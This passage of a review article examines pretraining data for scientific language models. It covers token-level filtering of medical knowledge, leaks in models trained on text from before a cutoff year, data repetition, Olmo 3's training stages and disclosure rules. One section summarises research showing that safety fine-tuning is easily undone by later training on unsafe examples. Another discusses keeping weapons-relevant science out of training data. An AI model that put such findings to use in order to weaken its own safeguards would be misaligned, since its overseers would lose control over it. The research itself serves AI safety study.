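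If they are right, filtering suits some purposes of a science-only corpus better than others. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted systems that couldn't model people. Some knowledge of people is specialised, such as the results of experiments on persuasion, but most of it is spread thinly through all human writing, including scientific papers. Filtering probably affects this knowledge more as it would a tendency than as it would a fact in virology, although nobody has run the equivalent of *Deep Ignorance* to test this.

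### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, but unwanted material often appears on pages about something else. GPT-2 was trained on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. The model learned enough from these phrases to produce basic French when given examples in a prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping everything else, including biology. One of their sample documents, about growing vegetables without soil, briefly mentions illnesses from contaminated food. A token filter can delete that mention and keep the rest of the document.

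To label tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They picked out about 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". Running the autoencoder on an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions because it needs the surrounding context to tell whether a word like "virus" is being used in its medical or computing sense.

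They then tried two ways of training on the labelled text. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no reward for predicting them. If *m*<sub>t</sub> is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss on a document becomes

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* and *x*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

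Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same loss in medical prediction, token filtering consistently harmed biology prediction less than document filtering. They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the slowdown, which is how many times less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

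The 7,000-fold slowdown is a rough estimate. Training compute for models like these grows with about the square of their size, so an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute would have about 84 times fewer parameters, or roughly 21 million. The smallest models in the scaling experiment had 61 million, so the estimate seems to extrapolate beyond the measured range. Token filtering also acts directly on the loss used to calculate the slowdown, which makes filtering look more effective on this measure, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge.

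Other tests support the general finding. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance. They did no worse than unfiltered models on other sciences or the humanities, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. A model trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly 10 times less often than an unfiltered one, according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times less often, according to a figure caption. One of its wrong answers was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

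Token filtering didn't make the models harder to control, although the work on toxicity suggests it might. After training on examples of refusing medical questions, the model with token removal refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't, which is enough for it to refuse medical questions as a whole. Models trained on filtered text had trouble with finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have them refuse one and discuss the other.

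Even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly flipping some decisions of the best classifier, which already disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting far more text. Large enough models still learned most of what they needed from the remaining text, but every model lost some general ability.

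It is an open question whether filtering will still keep a subject out of larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in the prompt.

### Models that should know nothing after a certain year

It is easier to tell what a filter missed when it sorts text by date than by a topic such as medicine, whose boundary is hard to define. Several groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff year, so any later fact that such a model can state is a leak or a lucky guess. Economists want these models for testing forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions a series of twelve English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, built so that a forecasting model can't have read about the events it is supposed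 to predict.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases. Yet when asked who was US president in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

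Levine and colleagues describe two main sources of such leaks, modern documents with the wrong date and old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. Transcription is a third source, because the best software for reading scans of old print is a modern model, which sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. Post-training can also introduce modern habits. The developers used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier, smaller version wrote in the list format of web articles. Synthetic textbooks similarly carry the influence of their generator's broad training.

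Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close these routes. They stripped library stamps and publishers' details from 54 billion tokens of text, and in post-training they accepted only answers made from words in the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. The output of their 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, still included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both leaks to a flaw in the catalogue, where the recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so volumes from decades later were treated as pre-1913 text.

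They also measured how often such models leak, using 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. The stricter score requires both correct information about the event and the correct year, while the looser one requires only the information.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
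| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leaks are rare, but a model's answers may not show everything it learned from its training text. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it could hardly answer questions about its own period either. TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers about only 6% of the events before its cutoff, so its failure to answer questions about most later events is weak evidence that they were missing from its corpus. A stronger model trained on the same text would probably reveal more. Luo and colleagues add that their questions can't detect modern social values, which may also have leaked in.

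Filtering by date can sometimes keep out later information more completely. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models with recent yearly cutoffs that correctly completed 76 of 80 statements about major events before their cutoffs and none about later events or presidents. This may be because recent text has more reliable dates than scanned books, but the test was also much smaller.

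A science-only corpus could have similar errors, because its developers also sort whole sources by label. A journal catalogued under chemistry may print editorials, obituaries and letters about university politics. A textbook may open with a chapter on the life of its subject's founder. Developers would need a filter that checks the text within each document to find these passages, and such filters also make errors.

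A model trained on a perfectly clean corpus may still learn the missing skill from its prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. One model, given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that undoes the shift. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples, and did far worse than models trained on the web. But the larger ones did better, which suggests that excluded skills become easier to pick up from a prompt as models improve.

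### Science contains the hazards

The filters at Anthropic and in *Deep Ignorance* targeted knowledge that comes from laboratories. Restricting a corpus to science removes the web's abuse and conspiracy theories but keeps the virology, toxicology and nuclear physics, which then make up a larger share of the training data. A developer worried about weapons therefore needs to filter a science-only corpus more than a broad one.

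The filtering is also more expensive. Consider a filter that wrongly removes 30% of harmless biology, because it looks so much like the target, but only 1% of other harmless text. Say that biology makes up 3% of a broad corpus and 30% of a scientific one. The shares of harmless text lost are

$$0.03 \times 0.30 + 0.97 \times 0.01 \approx 1.9\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.01 = 9.7\%$$

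These numbers are invented, but they fit Anthropic's finding that performance on ordinary chemistry and biology drops first. Being somewhat worse at biology is acceptable in a general chatbot but not in a model built for biologists. Biologists are also the people most likely to ask legitimate questions close to dangerous topics.

Token filtering would reduce this loss but not remove it. Rathi and Radford also suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. Most of the effect of filtering comes early in relearning, so the developer could add the missing subject later at a reasonable cost instead of pretraining twice, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an outsider.

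### Running out of papers

The other difficulty is that there is too little scientific text for a long training run. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of it, slightly less than Galactica's corpus, and plans to train on 10 trillion tokens. Training on science alone would take 100 passes over the same text, while a mixture with 5% science would take five. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 1.17 trillion tokens of academic and technical text. Training on that text alone would still take about 8.5 passes for a run of 10 trillion tokens, and about 31 for a run of 36 trillion, the length of Qwen3's.

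In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text. They fitted a formula, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, for the amount of new text that a repeated corpus is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *E* is the number of passes, and *R*\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. *D'* never exceeds *U*(1 + *R*\*), however large *E* becomes. If *R*\* were 15, for example, repeating 100 billion tokens could never be worth more than training on 1.6 trillion new ones, and most of a 10-trillion-token run on them would be wasted.

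Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model trained on repeated text, they worked out how much new text would have given a model of the same size the same loss. If this is *U*<sub>eq</sub>, and the repeated run used *D* tokens in all, the average value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

which is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they are useless. For a second pass it was between 0.87 and 1.02. The number of passes at which it falls to one half depended mainly on the number of training tokens for each of the model's *N* parameters:

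$$R_c \approx 2.7 \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

This gives about five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300. For Galactica, with 450 billion tokens and 120 billion parameters, it gives 3.7 passes, and Galactica began overfitting at the start of the fifth. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters. The same caution applies to the estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would reach the halfway point after about 15 passes, far short of 100.

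Too much repetition can make a model worse. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The 2023 formula can't represent this, because it treats a repeat as useless at worst. The problem also grows with model size. When the amount of distinct text stayed fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Larger collections can be repeated more times, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows this mathematically for a much simpler kind of model. But models can grow much faster than the supply of scientific papers.

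Chai and Xiong found that repeating one chunk of text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats through training. More predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated, so repeating the patents and standardised methods sections in a technical corpus may stop helping sooner.

Developers can usefully repeat scarce text more times if they mix it with plentiful general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that combined general text with a small amount of target text, such as scientific papers or mathematics. The best results on the target came with as many as 15 to 20 repeats, far more than studies of a single source had found useful. At that rate, 100 billion tokens of science could fill 15% to 20% of a 10-trillion-token run. The models had at most 805 million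 parameters, and the best number of repeats varied with the compute budget and the amount of target text, so 15 to 20 repeats may not be the best number for a run that long. Still, the results suggest that adding general text can make a fixed supply of papers more useful for learning science.

Repetition also multiplies a filter's mistakes. If the filter missed an unwanted document, the model would train on it 100 times in the science-only run and five times in the broad run. Galactica was far better at naming frequently cited papers than rarely cited ones, so the number of repeats probably affects how much a model learns from a leaked document. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models went through their text only slightly more than once, so their results don't cover a corpus that is repeated many times.

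## When in training do developers now use science text?

Developers of the best-documented models of 2025 start with broad text and give mathematics and code much more weight near the end of training. But they also include a good deal of technical text from the start, and they mostly add exercises at the end, not papers.

### The three stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the clearest case because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage along with the two models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. After pretraining and midtraining, the institute trained both models in a third stage to handle texts of up to 65,536 tokens, eight times the earlier limit. This stage used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

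The table gives the percentage of each kind of text. The first column covers all the text Ettinger and colleagues had collected for pretraining. Two-thirds of the third stage's text came from the midtraining mixture, and the figures for that stage are based on the assumption that this text kept the mixture's proportions.

| Kind of text | Collected | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
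| General web pages | 87 | 76 | 22 | 15 |
| Academic PDFs | 10 | 14 | 5 | 37 |
| Code | 1.5 | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| Mathematics, including arXiv | 0.6 | 3.4 | 19 | 13 |
| Science-heavy web crawl | – | – | 5 | 3 |
| Questions, instructions and worked reasoning | – | – | 28 | 19 |

Even the first stage leaned towards science. PDFs, code and mathematics made up 12.5% of the collected text but 24% of the pretraining tokens. The search for the best mixture also strongly favoured web pages about science, mathematics and software. Training went over the code about three times and the mathematical web pages four and a half times, but used only about a third of the collected web pages.

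In midtraining, the share of mathematics and code rose sharply, but the share of academic PDFs fell by more than half. The share of PDFs rose again in the third stage, mainly because they are long. Ettinger and colleagues inserted generated tasks into some of them, such as counting how often a word occurs or writing a dinner-party conversation about one of the document's terms. The larger model still trained on about 95% of its PDF text during pretraining.

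Most of the mathematics in midtraining was synthetic. For one dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. For another, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. The team took general web pages from the top tenth by quality score and kept their natural mix of topics, because favouring science no longer improved results at this stage.

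Ettinger and colleagues keep small, valuable sources for midtraining because such sources would hardly register earlier. One collection of mathematics exercises held 10.7 billion tokens. A single pass over it would make up

$$\frac{10.7}{5930} \approx 0.2\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{10.7}{100} \approx 11\%$$

of pretraining and midtraining respectively. Midtraining is also cheap to repeat. It took about a day and a half for the larger model, compared with about 45 days for pretraining, and the team tested candidate mixtures in five rounds of full-length runs before settling on one.

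### What the late stage changed

The scores below are averages over groups of tests. The last group includes HellaSwag, trivia questions and reading comprehension.

| Tests | 7B, after pretraining | 7B, after midtraining | 32B, after pretraining | 32B, after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
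| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| General | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 |

The smaller model's mathematics score more than doubled. Both models improved more on multiple-choice questions outside science than on scientific ones. Practice with the multiple-choice format may explain much of this. In a small trial, training on the questions made from Reddit discussions led to an MMLU score about 3 points higher than training on the same amount of web text.

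Some of the improvement would have come with any reasonable text, because developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, which usually raises scores. Ettinger and colleagues' most useful experiment controls for this by comparing three midtraining runs of equal length, all of which kept some general web pages.

| Midtraining mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | General |
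|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| No mathematics, code or worked reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |

The technical text raised mathematics scores by about 30 points but did not improve multiple-choice science scores. Leaving out the questions and instructions raised mathematics and code scores slightly but lowered every other score, including science. Concentrating on mathematics and code late in training is therefore a poor way to prepare a model even for science exams. The experiment can't show what the web pages contributed, because every run included them.

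Part of the mathematics gain came from practice on problems modelled on the tests. The team removed copies of test questions from the midtraining data, but new problems in the same style remained. The gain also shrank in the third stage, when long documents replaced a third of the exercises. The smaller model lost 5.4 points in mathematics, and the larger one lost 8.3.

Ettinger and colleagues say that their emphasis on science made the models slightly worse at general knowledge than OLMo 2, the previous generation. Some of the smaller model's losses were larger. Its score on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* fell from 70.8 to 60.4, and on HellaSwag from 82.2 to 77.7, while its MATH score more than doubled, from 19.1 to 40.0. The larger model improved on the science subjects of MMLU (64.7 to 70.8) but got worse at medical exam questions (62.2 to 53.8), so it did not improve in every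 science. The two generations also differ in design and training length, and nobody has isolated the effect of the data mixture.

Other open models show the same late jump. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a specialised mixture that OLMo 2's developers introduced near the end of pretraining. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 12.7 in mathematics before this stage and 41.7 after it. Stanford's Marin 8B went from 11.2 to 40.5 between two phases of its training, and the Apertus project's 8-billion-parameter model went from 19.2 to 29.3 over its last two phases. These scores fit the pattern of broad text first and technical text later, but on their own they don't show how much of each jump came from the data rather than the smaller adjustments.

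### Would the exercises work better from the start?

Olmo 3's midtraining data included about 8 billion tokens of worked reasoning, in which a model thinks through a problem before answering. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of data is more useful during pretraining. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The first model trained on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning problems with answers replaced 20% of that corpus.

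The researchers used two collections of problems. The large one held 336 billion tokens of uneven quality, of which 56% were mathematics, 17% code and the rest science and general reasoning. The small one held 1.2 million examples with long, careful solutions. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model, or trained it further, on the small collection. The second column of scores comes from harder tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

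| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model without early reasoning data still scored lower, averaging 37.9 compared with 56.7 for the model with both collections. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, they scored 12.3 and 45.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, they scored 28.2 and 31.7, neither far above the 25 expected from guessing.

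Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. When they doubled the first model's fine-tuning data, its score rose only to 34.0, below the lowest score among the other three models.

However, the first model had far less reasoning data in total. Twenty percent of a trillion tokens is 200 billion. The ordinary fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so even if every example had reached the limit, one pass would have covered only

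$$4.8 \text{ million} \times 32{,}000 \approx 154 \text{ billion tokens}$$

and the other models had this fine-tuning as well. The experiment therefore compares much reasoning data with little, as well as early with late. A fairer test would give the first model the same 200 billion tokens in a midtraining stage, which is close to what Olmo 3's developers did on a smaller scale.

The comparison between collections has a similar flaw. The small collection's 1.2 million examples would have to average 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens in one pass, so the model must have gone through them many times. This repetition may explain the small collection's weaker result, which Akter and colleagues suggest came from a lack of variety. The small collection's extra benefit after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning used the same examples.

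In fine-tuning, quality mattered more than quantity. Models given reasoning data early in training averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality collection and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large one. Doubling the amount of uneven-quality data lowered one model's mathematics score by 4.9 points.

Replacing a fifth of a broad corpus with mostly technical exercises did no measurable harm to general skills, which may be the most encouraging result for developers of scientific models. The average on four tests of common sense, reading and school science was 75.6 without this reasoning data and 76.5 with it. Ettinger and colleagues kept exercises out of pretraining partly because such collections are usually too small to matter there, but a generated collection of 336 billion tokens is large enough.

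### Science projects that start with general text

Even developers building a scientific model now rely on general text. AuroraGPT is a planned open model for science, named after the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *LLMs on Aurora* (2025), a set of slides from the laboratory's computing facility (ALCF), includes scientific journals, arXiv, PubMed and government archives in its data plan. The plan also includes news, history, law and the humanities, along with Dolma, a public collection that contains Common Crawl and the old books of Project Gutenberg. The slides mention a run with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, but they give no mixture weights or test results, so they are evidence only of what the team intended.

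In *Intern-S1* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory started with another developer's finished general model, Qwen3-235B, and continued training it on 5 trillion tokens of text, more than 2.5 trillion of them scientific. The scientific text alone is over 20 times the size of Galactica's whole corpus. But Qwen3 had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the added science makes up only about 6% of the total, a similar share to Minerva's.

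To find that much scientific text, the team searched web data with classifiers for six fields, including chemistry and materials science. Human evaluators found that this raised the share of text from the wanted fields from about 2% to 50%. Because the other half was about other subjects, the count of 2.5 trillion scientific tokens may be too high. The team filtered life science strictly and materials science loosely because the web has far more life science text.

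PDFs were the other main source. Software that converts PDFs to text often garbles equations. The more accurate models were 20 times slower, so the team sent them only the pages with many equations or symbols, about 5% of pages from archives and 3% from the web.

According to its developers, Intern-S1 did much better than other open models in scientific fields, beat leading closed models at planning molecule synthesis and predicting crystal stability, and stayed competitive with open models on general reasoning. How much the scientific text contributed is uncertain, because the developers didn't train a second copy of Qwen3 on 5 trillion general tokens for comparison. Image data and reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task, including creative writing and chat, also shaped the model. A larger model, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), followed.

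### A technical focus and weak factual recall

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, were trained on text that OpenAI described as focused on science, engineering, code and general knowledge. Their results could be read as showing a drawback of this technical emphasis. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. None of the models could search the web. The figures are percentages of all questions.

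| Test | Answer | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| PersonQA | Wrong | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI attributes the weak results to size, because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The gap between the two gpt-oss models fits this explanation. But training on a corpus with few biographies and little news could produce the same scores, and distinguishing the two causes would require comparing models of the same size trained on different corpora.

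The share of wrong answers also depends on how often a model declines to answer. The larger gpt-oss model left about 5% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and the smaller one about 2%. A developer can reduce made-up answers without changing the pretraining data, as Microsoft did by training phi-4 to decline many such questions.

An outside evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), found the models stronger in mathematics and physics than in the humanities and professional subjects, and links this to their training data. But in its tests the smaller model scored higher than the larger one on MMLU, 69% to 66%. This reversal suggests a problem with the test settings, so the evaluation is weak evidence for any claim about the training data.

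### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

If later training only covers over what a model learned first, then science added at the end may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models behave somewhat like springs. When further training disturbs a model, its behaviour moves away from each dataset it has learned by an amount inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

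$$|D_i| \times \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

Here |*D*<sub>i</sub>| is the size of dataset *i*, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training a billion, a small disturbance would move the model a thousand times further from its safety training than from its pretraining.

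In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a dataset in three steps, saving a copy after each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when moving a later copy back towards an earlier one, a pattern they call resistance. The gap ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721).

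The second effect, rebound, is about how quickly fine-tuning wears off. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one small model that had more pretraining.

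The first test has another possible explanation. The loss on a text depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on how far the model is from it:

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{text}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{text} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

where *H* is the text's own unpredictability. If the earlier copies simply wrote more predictable answers, training on them would give a lower loss without any pull towards pretraining. In the second test, the unsafe examples pushed the models in a definite direction, so the decline shows that safe behaviour is easy to undo, and not necessarily that a model left alone would return to its old habits.

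The theory also treats a model as if it learned all its datasets together, but real training presents them in order, and the last 2% of Olmo 3's training greatly changed its mathematics score. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the effect across full pretraining and alignment, and that their derivation depends on an assumption about how data are distributed.

Results from other experiments are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data was much harder to undo than post-training safeguards, but Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs kept their effect through post-training even when added late.

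Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text but not its kind. Their theory implies that a model would revert towards the kind of text it was pretrained on, whether general or scientific, but nobody has compared a general model given late scientific training with one pretrained on science.

### What developers disclose

The evidence for a common recipe comes from unusually open projects. Akter and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that developers of most leading models disclose little about their pretraining data and even less about midtraining. Many companies release a model for download but withhold its training data. OpenAI's description of the gpt-oss training data lists subjects but doesn't give their proportions or the order in which they were used.

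Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main data sources and the approximate amount of data. Developers can complete it without revealing how much of each source they used in each training stage, so readers can't tell from the summaries whether the strongest models follow Olmo 3's order.

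Benchmark scores don't show what mixture of data a model was trained on. After post-training, an updated version of the larger Olmo 3 model scored 96.2 on MATH, compared with 95.4 for Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size whose developers haven't released its corpus. On GPQA, the Olmo model scored 57.5 and Qwen3 32B scored 67.3. Olmo's open recipe can evidently produce a strong model, but quite different mixtures could lead to similar mathematics scores.
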